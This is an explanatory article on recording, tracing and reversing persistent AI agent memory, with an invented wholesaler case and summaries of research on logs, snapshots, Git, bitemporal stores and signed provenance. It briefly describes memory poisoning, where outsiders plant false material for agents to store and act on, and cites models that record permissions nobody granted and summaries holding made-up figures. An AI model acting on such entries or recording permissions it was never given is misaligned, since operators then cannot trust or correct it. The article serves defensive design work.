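# Versioning, provenance and rollback of persistent agent memory

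## What is persistent agent memory, and why would it need an undo?

Persistent agent memory is information that an AI agent stores outside its model's weights and reads again in later sessions. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools such as search, email or code. Its weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay the same between sessions, so an agent without a separate store starts each session without any information from the last one. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a debugging assistant without memory that retries on Monday the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

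An agent with persistent memory carries forward what it learned in earlier sessions, including anything it misread, and may act on a misreading for months before anyone notices. Versioning (keeping earlier states of the memory), provenance (recording where each stored claim came from) and rollback (returning to an earlier state) are meant to make such errors visible and reversible. Software developers and database administrators have relied on all three for decades. These practices are harder to apply to agents, because an agent keeps rewriting its own notes and acts on them between rewrites.

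### Writing, retrieving, consolidating

An entry is one stored item of memory, such as a fact, a preference, a summary or a rule. Du describes what happens to entries as a loop, which comes down to two formulas:

a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

M′ = U(M, x, a, o, r)

In the first, x is the current input (a user's message, say, or the output of a tool), M is the whole memory, and R(M, x) is the set of entries retrieved for that input. The model π chooses an action a based on the input, the retrieved entries and its current goals g. In the second, the update step U produces the new memory M′ from the old one, the input, the action, what happened next (o) and any signal of success (r).

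The model usually sees only R(M, x), so a bad entry can go unread for weeks until a related input causes it to be retrieved. The agent's actions also feed into the memory update, and the updated memory influences its later actions, which is why Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps afterwards. Some systems write to memory by fixed rules, such as summarising after a set number of turns. Others let the model control writes by calling a memory tool, and a few train the model specifically to do this.

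The update step often consolidates entries as well as adding them. Consolidation is the rewriting of several entries into a shorter summary, profile or rule. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the agent condenses these corrections into a standing preference for DD/MM/YYYY. The result is a derived entry, meaning one the agent made from other entries. Some products now consolidate in bulk. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for a feature in research preview, describes a background job that reads a memory store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a reorganised copy of the store, merging duplicates and replacing contradicted entries with the latest value. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes a process of the same name that draws on many conversations to keep what ChatGPT remembers about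 a user current.

Consolidation can do harm even when all its inputs are correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could solve every time without memory. They then had the model distil lessons from correct solutions to those same puzzles. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the model distilled all the solutions in one pass, but fell to 52.6% by the tenth round when it updated its notes after each puzzle. The set was small, but the drop recurred when they repeated the experiment. On a wider set of 33 puzzles that the model could solve unaided, it failed 13 in all ten runs after ten rounds of rewriting. The newer GPT-5.5, with full control over its own memory, rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%.

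Zhang and colleagues trace part of the damage to rewrites that keep a rule but drop the note about which situation it held in.

### Where the entries live

The kind of store affects how easily a person can see a change and reverse it. Plain text files are the simplest, because anyone can open one and change a line. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself about build commands, debugging and the user's preferences. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, both load at the start of every session, though the agent's own notes load only up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. As a file grows, people can have less reason to trust it, even though they can still read all of it. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, warns that one file can gradually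 collect current guidance, old decisions, debugging notes and speculation.

A vector database suits larger collections, even those with millions of entries. It turns each entry into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and returns the entries nearest to the query. Du points out that this kind of search doesn't show which entries caused which. That makes errors harder to undo, because undoing one requires finding the entries that came from the bad one.

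Knowledge graphs store people, companies and things as nodes and the relations between them as labelled links. Some also record time. For example, the open-source Graphiti can keep the fact that one person used to manage a team alongside the fact that someone else manages it now. However, AAIF cites a user's report from January 2026 that Graphiti versions the links but can overwrite a node's attributes, which destroys their earlier values.

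User profiles are short descriptions of a person or customer that software extracts from many interactions. ChatGPT's memory consists largely of such profiles, and the developer tools Mem0 and LangMem build similar records. The hard part is deciding which details to keep long term. In AAIF's example, a user who picks Python for one prototype has not declared a permanent preference for it.

Production systems usually mix these stores. MemGPT, an early design, keeps a small working memory in the text that the model reads on every call, along with a searchable database of past exchanges and a vector archive. The same fact may then be in several stores, and deleting it from one doesn't delete it from the others.

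### An invented example

In an invented example, an agent at a wholesaler reads on 3 March that a customer may take 60 days to pay for one order. It stores "this customer pays in 60 days" (entry A), omitting the limit to one order. At the end of the month, the agent writes a profile of the customer (entry B) that combines A with a correct address. From B it makes a rule about when to send payment reminders (entry C), and under that rule it chases nine invoices late.

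Somebody finds the wrong entry on 1 July, 120 days after it was written. This interval is called the discovery delay. During it, the agent has made 20 correct writes a day, or 2,400 in all, and the wholesaler would like to keep them.

Entry A is wrong, B is half right, and C is a reasonable inference from a false premise. The nine late reminders are external effects, meaning results outside the memory, so editing the memory cannot change when they were sent.

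### Why a stored error differs from a wrong reply

If the agent had only told a clerk on 3 March that the customer pays in 60 days, the error would not have carried over to the next session, whether or not the clerk checked it. But once the claim is in memory, every later session that retrieves it starts with the error.

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how an error persists through an agent's memory and through the user's next question. They built 144 simulated conversations of 15 turns each and put one false statement into the assistant's reply at turn 3. They then let the error pass through the memory, the question, both or neither. In ordinary replies it faded quickly. With Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models tested, the error appeared 58 percentage points more often after one turn than in the clean conversations, but only 4 points more often after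 twelve turns. The error lasted longer in answers to direct questions about the fact, and the memory route contributed more to this than the question route did. Someone who reads only the agent's ordinary replies could easily conclude that the error has gone.

They also tested repairs. Correcting the dialogue alone removed 27.5% of the error's remaining influence, correcting the memory alone removed 70.2%, and correcting both removed 98.3%. These figures are encouraging, but a large caveat is that the repairs were made within three turns of the error, when little had yet been based on it. The type of memory also mattered. A running summary that the system kept rewriting gradually lost the error, though rewriting can also lose true information, and nobody chooses what is lost. A memory that stored each exchange as a separate entry kept the error.

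A stored error does more harm when the agent has nothing else to consult. *MemDoctor* (2026) tracked planted errors through the memory of agents that handle both images and text, in 20 test scenes. By the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted values were still in memory, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the tainted record as if it were evidence. A distortion raised the failure rate by 10 percentage points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer, and by 68 points when nothing else did. The test is small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that keeping the original material considerably limits the harm.

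Stored errors can also lead to new ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents (2025)* describes this in an agent that plans driving routes. The agent retrieves a faulty record as an example, performs the current task worse because of it, and stores the result as a new record. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a longer cycle that they call error reproduction. A wrong rule shapes the agent's actions, the actions leave records, and the agent later infers a new rule from those records that repeats the mistake. This can happen even if the original rule is gone.

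At the wholesaler, deleting A would leave B and C in place. Deleting all three would still leave the records of nine invoices chased late, and the agent might well infer from those records again that this customer pays in 60 days.

The evidence for this cycle is suggestive at best. Wang and colleagues labelled a stored rule as suspect if tasks that used it succeeded less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a suspect ancestor were more often suspect themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. They claim no causal effect, since some rules may come up in harder tasks. There is firmer evidence that storing rules can lower an agent's success rate. On simulated household tasks, an agent running on Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its rules after each task and 26.7% when it kept them. With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next,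 the gap was smaller, at 96.0% against 92.7%.

Finally, memory guides action, often without anyone looking at it again. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, points out that a stored preference can silently set the defaults of a tool call, and that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in retrieval. In the same way, the rule in Entry C triggers the wait all nine times without anyone at the wholesaler deciding to wait.

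### What a repair would need

Bad entries come in three kinds. A mistaken entry, such as entry A, was false when the agent wrote it. An outdated entry was true at first and became false later, as in OpenAI's example of ChatGPT still suggesting takeaway food in Singapore after the user's trip has ended. A planted entry comes from an outsider who hides false material in a web page, document or code repository so the agent will store it and act on it later.

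Outdated and planted entries need different clean-up. An outdated entry was right for a while, so decisions that relied on it during that time may need no correction. A planted entry casts doubt on everything else the agent took from the same source.

On 1 July the wholesaler needs a write log, a time-ordered record of every addition, change and deletion, to establish what the memory held in March. It needs provenance to trace C back to B, B back to A, and A back to a concession on one order. It also needs a way to find the fault, because people will probably notice a late reminder, which is three steps removed from the entry that caused it. Finally, it needs a way to correct the memory. Rollback would return the memory to an earlier version but put the 2,400 sound writes at some risk. Selective repair would remove or correct the bad entry and its consequences and keep the rest, if someone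 can tell them apart.

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in stages so that developers can correct the faults they find in use before the next stage. This approach assumes that a fault can still be corrected when someone finds it. If an agent has spent months building on a wrong memory entry, its operators can correct the fault only if they can trace the entry, reverse it and repair what followed from it.

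## How can every change to memory be recorded?

The wholesaler can find out on 1 July what its agent's memory held in March only if the old versions still exist. Software keeps them in four main ways. It can overwrite entries and record each change in a separate log, compute the current memory from a log of changes, save a complete snapshot at every write, or keep the notes as text files under version control. The choice is mostly a trade-off between using more storage and doing more work later to recover an old state.

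### Overwriting, with a log on the side

The simplest design keeps one current copy of each entry and replaces it when the entry changes. Microsoft's *Event Sourcing Pattern*, a guide for software developers, warns that this loses the history unless a separate log records each operation. On 3 March the agent's software would therefore put entry A into the memory and also add a line to the write log with the time, the type of operation and the text.

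Whether anyone can reverse the change depends on what that line contains. Fowler (2005), in *Event Sourcing*, compares two ways of recording a deposit. A program can reverse "add $10" by subtracting $10, but it can't reverse "set the account to $110" because the record doesn't include the earlier balance. Edits to an agent's notes usually replace one text with another, so the log has to keep the old text as well as the new.

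The weakness of this design is that the memory works without the log. If a developer edits the database by hand, or a consolidation job skips the logging code, the log no longer matches the memory and nobody gets a warning.

### Rebuilding the memory from its log

Event sourcing removes that weakness by making the log the only way in. Every change first becomes an event, and the program computes the memory by applying the events in order, starting from nothing:

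Mₙ = apply(eₙ, Mₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the latest event and Mₙ is the memory after it. To get the memory as it stood at the end of 2 March, the program stops after the last event of that day. Fowler adds that if an old event turns out to be wrong, the program can replace it with the correct one and replay everything after it to compute what the state should have been.

In Fowler's examples of ships and accounts, the same events always produce the same result. But a language model may write two different profiles when it consolidates the same entries twice. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a runtime that avoids this problem by recording every model response in the log. It files each response under a hash of the full request. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the request, and in practice any change to the request changes the hash. During a replay, ActiveGraph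 looks up the recorded response instead of calling the model again. A strict mode compares the replay with the original event by event and stops at the first difference.

In Nakajima's demonstration, investment research on three companies produced 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs from stored responses gave identical logs. Storing responses makes the history reproducible but doesn't make the model predictable. If someone corrects an early event and this changes a later request, the new request matches no stored hash, so the runtime calls the model again. At the wholesaler, replaying the uncorrected log would reproduce profile B word for word, but replaying it with entry A corrected would need a new call to write B, which could introduce a new mistake.

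A replay must also not affect other systems. Fowler puts a gateway between the program and those systems to hold back outgoing messages during a replay. Without one, replaying the spring's events would send the customer the same nine payment reminders again. The gateway may also have to store other systems' responses, such as the exchange rate on a given day.

Several recent agent systems use this design. *L3M* (2026) replays a session, rewinds it or branches off from an earlier point by running the same computation over different stretches of one log. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) applies the design to what coding agents know about a conversation, so the software can rebuild any summary or index from the events. *Springdrift* (2026), a runtime for long-lived agents, also derives its state from append-only text files, but by default it loads at most the last 30 days into its fast working copy.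 By 1 July, the event of 3 March would be outside that window but still in the files.

Such limits exist because replay takes longer as the log grows. Event sourcing is also hard to add to a system built without it, as Fowler points out, so a wholesaler that first wants it on 1 July is too late to use it for this error.

### A snapshot at every write

ChronoMem makes the opposite trade. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, built it as a layer on top of Google's open-source Agent Development Kit. When a user tells the agent about a move to New York, for example, the write goes through four steps:

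1. The software appends an event to the log, with a sequence number and the time.
2. It saves a snapshot of the whole memory as it stands after the change.
3. It stores a description of the change: the facts added, updated or removed, a short summary in plain language, the type of operation, and labels such as the session.
4. It moves a pointer called HEAD to the new version. The agent reads only from the version that HEAD points to.

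All four steps run in one database transaction, so either all of them take effect or none does, and a crash can't leave an event without its snapshot.

The descriptions also work as an index. A user can ask to go back to before the Paris trip, and the software searches the descriptions without opening the snapshots. In tests, however, it often picked the wrong version. To restore the chosen version, ChronoMem loads one snapshot and moves HEAD. It then deletes the later versions to keep the history in a single line, so the wholesaler could not return to the memory of 1 July by the same route.

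Su and colleagues give no storage figures, but the arithmetic is simple. If each of n writes adds s bytes, a log takes up n × s bytes, while full snapshots take up s × n(n + 1)/2. Suppose the wholesaler's memory starts empty on 3 March and each of the 2,400 later writes adds one kilobyte:

| Design | Storage after 2,400 writes | Work to restore an earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting with a separate log | 4.8 MB | Undo the later changes one by one |
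| Append-only log alone | 2.4 MB | Replay up to 2,400 events |
| Log and one snapshot a day | about 148 MB | Load a snapshot, then replay up to 20 events |
| Log and a snapshot at every write | about 2.9 GB | Load a snapshot |

Even 2.9 GB is a small amount of storage for one agent. But doubling the number of writes roughly quadruples the figure, so frequent snapshots of a large memory soon take up a lot of space. A daily snapshot provides most of the speed in about a twentieth of the space.

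Another remedy is copy-on-write storage, in which a new snapshot shares all unchanged data with the previous one. MatrixOrigin's *Memoria*, an open-source memory layer, uses this method for snapshots, branches and rollback, but its documentation has no measurements of how much storage it saves.

### Text files under Git

Git is the version-control program that most software developers use. It stores a folder's history as a series of commits. Each commit contains a saved state of the folder, an author, a date, a message and a link to the previous commit. Git stores identical files only once, so a commit that changes one note out of a hundred takes little extra space.

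The agent company Letta keeps the memory of all its agents in Git, according to *MemFS*, its documentation for the feature. The agent edits its notes as ordinary files, and an edit becomes part of its memory everywhere once the agent commits it and pushes it to the shared copy. *Context Repositories*, Letta's announcement of the design, says every change comes with an informative message. Git records only the versions that are committed, so if an agent rewrites a note three times between two commits, only the last version is kept.

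In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026) compared the speed and storage use of Git and other kinds of store by loading the same 40 short lessons into each. Git took 15.4 milliseconds to write a lesson and 48 to read, and used 191 kilobytes. A plain text file took half a millisecond to write and used 69 kilobytes. A vector database took 30.4 milliseconds to write and 20.3 to read, and used 656 kilobytes. These delays matter little next to a model call that lasts seconds, but 40 lessons are too few to show how search would slow down after years of commits.

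They also tested whether the kind of store affects accuracy. On 500 maths problems, the model Qwen2.5-7B solved 66.6% with no memory, 65.8% with worked examples from Git and 68.2% with examples from a vector database. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier trial on 40 science questions, accuracy was 15 percentage points higher with Git than with no memory, but on 98 questions the difference was only one point. Memory clearly improved accuracy only when the stored example was nearly identical to the new problem, where the gain was 12 to 13.5 points.

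Shekar and colleagues conclude that Git provides a version history without reducing accuracy, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. When they compared the stores, none of them helped, so there was little accuracy to lose. In the test where memory did help, they inserted the example themselves, so the test doesn't show whether Git's keyword search would have found it.

Git's ability to merge two histories may be more useful to the wholesaler. Shekar and colleagues gave two agents five pairs of contradictory lessons and merged their memories. With one file per topic, Git flagged all five contradictions. When each file's name came from a hash of its contents, contradictory lessons could be merged without any warning. If the wholesaler kept one file per customer and a second agent recorded different payment terms, Git would flag a conflict with entry A at the next merge.

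### What a diff shows

A diff turns stored versions into something a person can check. The agent's diff for 3 March has 21 added lines, and one of them is entry A:

```
+ This customer pays in 60 days.
```

Anyone who knows the customer could spot that. A diff from 2 March to 1 July has more than 2,400 changes, and few people would read it to the end.

Line-by-line diffs work well for additions, but less well for summaries that an agent has rewritten. Suppose the agent had recorded the concession correctly and lost the limit only later, when it rewrote the customer's profile:

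```
- Based at 14 Mill Lane. On 3 March we agreed to 60 days for one order.
+ This customer, based at 14 Mill Lane, has had 60-day terms since 3 March.
```

The program marks one line as removed and one as added, as it would if the agent had only improved the wording. The address, the date and the number are unchanged. The error is the loss of three words, "for one order", and a reviewer who skims for changed facts will probably miss it. Zhang and colleagues traced part of the damage from repeated rewriting to this kind of loss. In a longer profile, the agent may also reorder the sentences, which makes nearly every line look changed.

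Storing one fact per line helps a little. A structural diff, such as ActiveGraph's, helps more because it compares stored objects and the relations between them. If the payment term had a separate field for the orders it covers, the diff would show that field going blank, but someone has to think of the field in advance.

A written description of each change, as in ChronoMem or a Git commit message, is easier to read than either kind of diff. But if the model that misread the concession also writes the description, it may well describe its mistaken edit as tidying the profile.

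### Approval before a write takes effect

A person can also check the diff before the change happens. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for memory operations across products, with an optional "governance channel" for review. When the agent asks to store an entry that needs approval, the software compares the proposal with the current memory and shows a reviewer the difference and any reasons the agent gave.

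While an entry awaits review, the database stores it with a special value in the field that normally records its deletion time. Searches skip every entry with a value in that field, so the agent can't retrieve the pending one. The reviewer can approve the entry, reject it or merge it with an existing one. Deletions and merges can go through the same review, and the software logs each decision with the reviewer's identity.

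Approval is off by default, and its obvious drawback is the time it takes reviewers. Munirathinam has not yet measured this time but plans a study with 10 to 20 operators. If each write took 30 seconds to review, the wholesaler's 20 daily writes would take ten minutes a day, or 20 hours over the 120 days. That is manageable for one agent but would be hard to justify for a hundred.

Thirty seconds also probably wouldn't have been enough. "This customer pays in 60 days" looks like an ordinary fact, and the diff compares it with the existing memory, not with the customer's message. The reviewer would have to open the message to see that the concession covered only one order.

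The reference software can be set to allow writes that fit a pattern automatically after a set number of consistent decisions about that pattern, and to log that it did so. This saves the most time on entries that look routine, as entry A did. Reviewing only the writes that affect payments or permissions would probably be a better use of the same hours. The channel can already select writes by policy rule, and Munirathinam plans finer rules based on an entry's source, type and content.

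### When a fact held and when the agent learned it

Version histories record when the memory changed, which may be months after the facts did. A bitemporal record keeps both times. Its valid time is the period when the fact was true in the world, and its transaction time is the period when it was stored in memory as current. Graphiti, the knowledge graph behind the memory product Zep, records the start and end of both periods with four timestamps on each link (*ElephantBroker*, 2026).

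Niksarli and Baheti (2026), in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, built a store that applies the same principle to whole memories. Each memory has a permanent identity and a chain of versions. An update closes the transaction time of the old version and adds a new one. A deletion closes both periods, but the software never physically removes a version. To find what the memory at time t held about the world at time v, it selects the versions that satisfy two conditions:

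valid_from ≤ v < valid_to

tx_from ≤ t < tx_to

A missing end date means that the period is still open. If the wholesaler's usual terms are 30 days, the store would hold two versions after the correction on 1 July:

| Version | Valid time | Transaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays in 60 days | from 3 March | 3 March to 1 July |
| Customer pays in 30 days, except for one order | from 3 March | from 1 July |

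A search on 2 July for the terms that applied on 15 April returns 30 days. A search for what the memory held on 1 May about the terms on 15 April returns 60 days, which explains the late reminders. The two periods also help distinguish a mistaken entry from an outdated one. If the customer had been on 60-day terms until June, the operator would have given that fact an end date in June.

The valid time is only as accurate as its source. In Niksarli and Baheti's store, the calling program supplies it, typically from the date of the conversation. People also speak loosely about time. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) gives the example of "last Friday", which a system has to convert into a date. An agent that converts it wrongly will store a precise but false period.

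Keeping every version can also make search worse. Niksarli and Baheti compared searching current versions with searching the full history on eight questions about the order and timing of events. The right answer was among the first ten results for five questions when they searched current versions, and for three when they searched the full history. Eight questions are too few to measure the loss, but its cause is fairly clear. The history search fetched 100 candidates before filtering them by date, and old versions crowded out the answer. They suggest a better ranking step. Interest in the approach is still growing, and *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists two more bitemporal systems from the same year, MemStrata and TOKI.

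### Showing that nobody altered the log

A log is weak evidence if its owner can quietly edit it. Memorywire's log is append-only because the program has no code that changes or deletes log lines. Anyone with write access to the database file can still change or delete them, as Munirathinam acknowledges. This matters most when the person investigating a loss, such as an auditor or the customer, doesn't trust the company that runs the agent.

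A hash chain makes such edits detectable. For each log line eᵢ the software computes

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is a hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the line before. If someone changes the line of 3 March, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Git's commits form a chain of this kind. However, someone who controls the whole file could recompute every hash from March onwards. The chain therefore needs an anchor beyond that person's reach, such as a copy of the latest hash in another organisation's hands, or signatures from a private key that the person doesn't have.

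*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) raises or lowers a memory's weight in retrieval as evidence comes in about its usefulness, and keeps a signed record of each change. The record binds together the memory's identifier, the old and new weights and the previous record. When Saidi tampered with a record, a signature and a live weight in a test database, the verification program caught all three. Over 20 measured changes, the median time per change was 4.9 milliseconds and the average storage was 966 bytes, not counting indexes. At that rate, the wholesaler's 2,400 writes would take about 12 seconds and 2.3 megabytes in total, so time and storage are poor reasons to go without signatures. The protection depends on the signing key staying secret.

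Checking a hash chain from the beginning takes longer as the log grows. A Merkle tree shortens the check. The software hashes each log line, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu et al., 2025) proposes such trees for logs of agents' actions. The log's operator regularly signs the current root together with the number of lines and the time.

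An inclusion proof shows that a line is in the log. The operator supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from that line to the root, and the checker uses them to recompute the root and compare it with the signed one. For 2,400 lines, the proof needs at most 12 hashes, because 2¹² is 4,096, which is 384 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. A consistency proof shows in a similar way that an earlier log forms the beginning of a later one, so the operator has only added lines. This check would fail if the operator removed a line, whether to hide something or to honour a person's request for deletion.

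The model for this is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates with which websites prove their identity. Under its standard, *RFC 9162*, if a log has issued a signed timestamp for an entry and can't later prove that it included the entry, the log has operated incorrectly. An auditor could hold the wholesaler to the same rule if the agent received a signed receipt for each write.

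An inclusion proof shows that an exact line is in the log with that root. The log may still be incomplete, since a write that bypassed it leaves no line and no receipt. The line may also be out of date, because a later one can replace it. Most importantly, the proof doesn't show that the line is true, since, as Saidi notes, someone can correctly sign a false claim. For entry A, a Merkle log could give the auditor strong evidence that the agent recorded 60-day terms in March and that nobody has changed the record since, but those terms would still conflict with the customer's other invoices, which were due in 30 days.

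## How can a stored claim be traced to its source?

A signed log shows what the agent recorded, but not why. To find out why, the operator has to follow entry C back through B and A to the customer's email, which still says that the 60 days apply to one order. This is possible only if the software saved each entry's provenance when the agent wrote it.

### What a traceable entry records

Besides its content, an entry needs about six fields. For the wholesaler they would look like this:

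| Field | Entry A | Entry B | Entry C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Customer pays in 60 days | Profile with 60-day terms and an address | Send reminders after 60 days |
| Source | Customer's email of 3 March | Sources of its parents | Sources of its parent |
| Time of writing | 3 March | 31 March | 1 April |
| Author | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Transformation | Extracted from a message | Merged from two entries | Inferred from a profile |
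| Parent entries | None | A and the address entry | B |
| Trust level | External | External, through A | External, through B |

"External" means that the claim came from outside the company, which is no sign that it is false.

Ding and colleagues propose a fuller record for each stored item:

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, t⟩

Here v is the content and a is the authority that allows the item to influence an action. The scope c specifies the users, tools, times and groups for which the agent may use the item. The field m defines how the item may change, p is its provenance, and r links it to the decisions and external effects it influenced. The type k marks it as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment, and t is the time. According to the paper, most memory systems represent only v explicitly. A scope field would have let the agent record the limit to one order, though the agent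 could still have left the field blank.

From entry C, the field p leads back to the email and the field r leads forward to the nine late reminders. Ding and colleagues also require every action to carry a pointer to the entries that justified it. The software has to save this pointer when the agent acts, because the memory may have changed by the time someone asks. An operator who notices one late reminder can then follow its pointer to C and find the other eight from there.

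A draft specification submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, would give the pointer a common format. The record of an agent's action would include the permission for the action and the source and trust state of the belief behind it.

### Older systems that stored their reasons

AI researchers worked on this problem long before language models. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a program that stores each belief with its justifications, which are mostly other beliefs. The program keeps a belief as long as at least one of its justifications holds. When someone withdraws a belief, the program rechecks everything that depended on it. If the operator withdrew A, the payment terms in B would lose their only justification, and so would C. If a signed contract also gave the customer 60 days, the program would keep the terms.

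In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) labelled each belief with the sets of basic assumptions from which it follows. Entry C would carry the label "the email grants 60 days on all orders", so the operator could see what it depends on without tracing it back through B. The program could also compare what follows with and without an assumption, and it recorded sets of assumptions that contradict one another.

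Database researchers asked a similar question about query results. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished the place a value was copied from and the input rows that caused a result to appear. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, turned such records into algebra, with multiplication for inputs used together and addition for alternative derivations. If D is the address entry and K is the contract, then

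B = A · D without the contract, and B = (A + K) · D with it.

Withdrawing A means setting it to zero. Without the contract, B also becomes zero and the correct address is lost along with the wrong terms, but with the contract, B becomes K · D and is kept. An agent that stores one fact per entry avoids this loss because the address has its own formula.

These methods rely on knowing exactly which inputs each step used. Those inputs are explicit in a database query or a logical rule, but a language model processes everything in its context at once, and its output doesn't list the parts that mattered. Recording the parents of an agent's entry therefore involves some guesswork.

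### How consolidation loses the source

Often nobody records a stored claim's parents. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can score well on recall tests while dropping the source attributions that a later audit needs. A profile merged from 40 emails also reads better without 40 references, so a model producing a tidy summary is likely to omit them.

Consolidation can remove both a claim's source and any doubt about it. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how consolidation turns hearsay into confidently worded facts, which agents then act on. In its tests, agents responded to how confident the wording was, not to the source. A bare assertion, an attributed one and one with a forged authoritative source all had the same effect, so a source note in the text of an entry may not make an agent more careful. The remedy that worked was a second source for the same claim, so that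 no decision rested on a single entry.

Limits on permission can disappear in the same way. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites concurrent work in which consolidation kept a claim but erased the constraints on who may act on it. It also cites work in which models that write memory recorded permissions nobody had granted, even without an attacker. Entry A is a mild case of this because it extends a concession on one order to every order.

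*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) compares agents' memory with the sleeper effect in psychology, in which people are still influenced by a claim from an unreliable source after forgetting where they heard it.

### Why a conclusion without its source can be worse than nothing

Losing the source also makes an error harder to correct once someone points it out. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, measured this with simple sums. In one problem, a shopper buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. A planted note lists the pens subtotal as $27, so the model arrives at $55. Kwon then started a new session in which the model had only a short memory of the old one, and told it that the pens subtotal was wrong without giving the right figure.

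When the memory kept the total of $55 but dropped the list of items, neither Llama-3.1-8B nor the much stronger Grok 4.3 ever recovered the right answer. When it kept the items but dropped the total, they recovered the answer at least 99% of the time. Padding the total-only memory with neutral text until it was at least as long as the itemized one made no difference. This part of the result follows almost from logic alone, since a model can't recompute a sum without its inputs.

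When Llama and Grok couldn't recover, both declined to answer every time if their memory was empty. If it held the stale total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%, and Grok's wrong answer was always the stale total. For four of the eight models, a stale memory did more harm than an empty one. The other four, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined in both conditions.

However, those models declined only when the format allowed it. Agents often have to fill in a required field when they call a tool, and Kwon tested this with a field that accepted only a number. The six models tested entered the stale total in 49% to 100% of cases. With an empty memory, they often entered a wrong number too, but never the stale total. The stale total is arguably more dangerous than an arbitrary wrong number, because a plausible figure that agrees with earlier records is less likely to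 look odd to a person.

Kwon proposes source-first notes. When space is short, the agent should drop the conclusion and keep the material from which it can work out the conclusion again. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that change retail orders, agents with source-first notes made the right change after a correction in 76% of cases, against 6% for agents whose notes kept only the conclusion. The comparison with empty memory did not carry over to this test, because some weaker models also made wrong changes with no memory.

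Existing products did poorly on the sums with their default settings. When Llama both wrote the memory and answered the questions, corrections succeeded 38% of the time with LangChain's running summary and 9% with Mem0. Having a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write the memory raised LangChain's figure to 88%, but Mem0 still did poorly. Its memories contained an average of 38 numbers that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Some were correct calculations and others were made up, but together they made the few figures that mattered hard to find.

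The test closest to the wholesaler's case used conversations of about 25 turns in which one dull detail, such as an exemption, determined an amount of money. Kwon had a model summarise each conversation without telling it which detail mattered. As the space for notes shrank, the success rate of corrections fell from 46% to zero with ordinary summaries, but stayed between 56% and 82% with notes written under a source-first instruction. "For one order" is the same kind of detail, and an ordinary summary would probably drop it early.

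The remedy can fail if the notes have room for only 15 of 16 items, because the model may add up the 15 and present the result as the full total. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in all 96 such cases. After Kwon added a line showing how many of the original items the note contained, Claude flagged the gap or declined in 94 of them. Llama mostly ignored the line, so for weaker models the software should compare the note with the full source before storing it.

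These are small, artificial tasks in which the source is short and easy to recognise. In a real deployment, the agent could store the original email's identifier with the conclusion. The identifier takes up almost no space, and storing it should work better than searching for the source later. When Kwon used vector search to look for the original figures, corrections succeeded only 9% of the time, because the conversation had stated the figures once and then repeated the wrong total many times.

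### Requiring evidence for every claim

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) build the link to the source into the memory's structure in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*. They argue that ordinary memory stores original statements, search cues and the model's inferences as the same kind of text, so an agent can't tell them apart later. In their example, a user mentions a first screenplay, a later project and a recent work. Without links between these mentions, an agent that is asked how many screenplays she has written may count stages of one work as separate works.

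Their system, MEMIR, stores word-for-word passages, cues such as names and dates, and claims as separate types. Only a claim can serve as a fact, and each claim x must satisfy

∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

where S is the set of stored passages and sup(x) is the set that supports x. In other words, every claim must point to at least one real passage. A search may find a passage or a name, but the answering model receives it only together with a claim it belongs to. If the evidence is too thin, the model's instructions tell it to say so.

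On BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about very long conversations, MEMIR scored 48.3 out of 100 on average, against 40.7 for the best of five other memory systems. The gain was larger on questions about contradictions, though MEMIR's score was still only 32.3, against 20.6. On the LoCoMo benchmark, MEMIR led in most categories, but a model acting as judge rated other systems higher on questions that combine several facts. Jin and colleagues measured the quality of answers, not how often the agent named the wrong source, so the evidence that MEMIR reduces misattribution is indirect.

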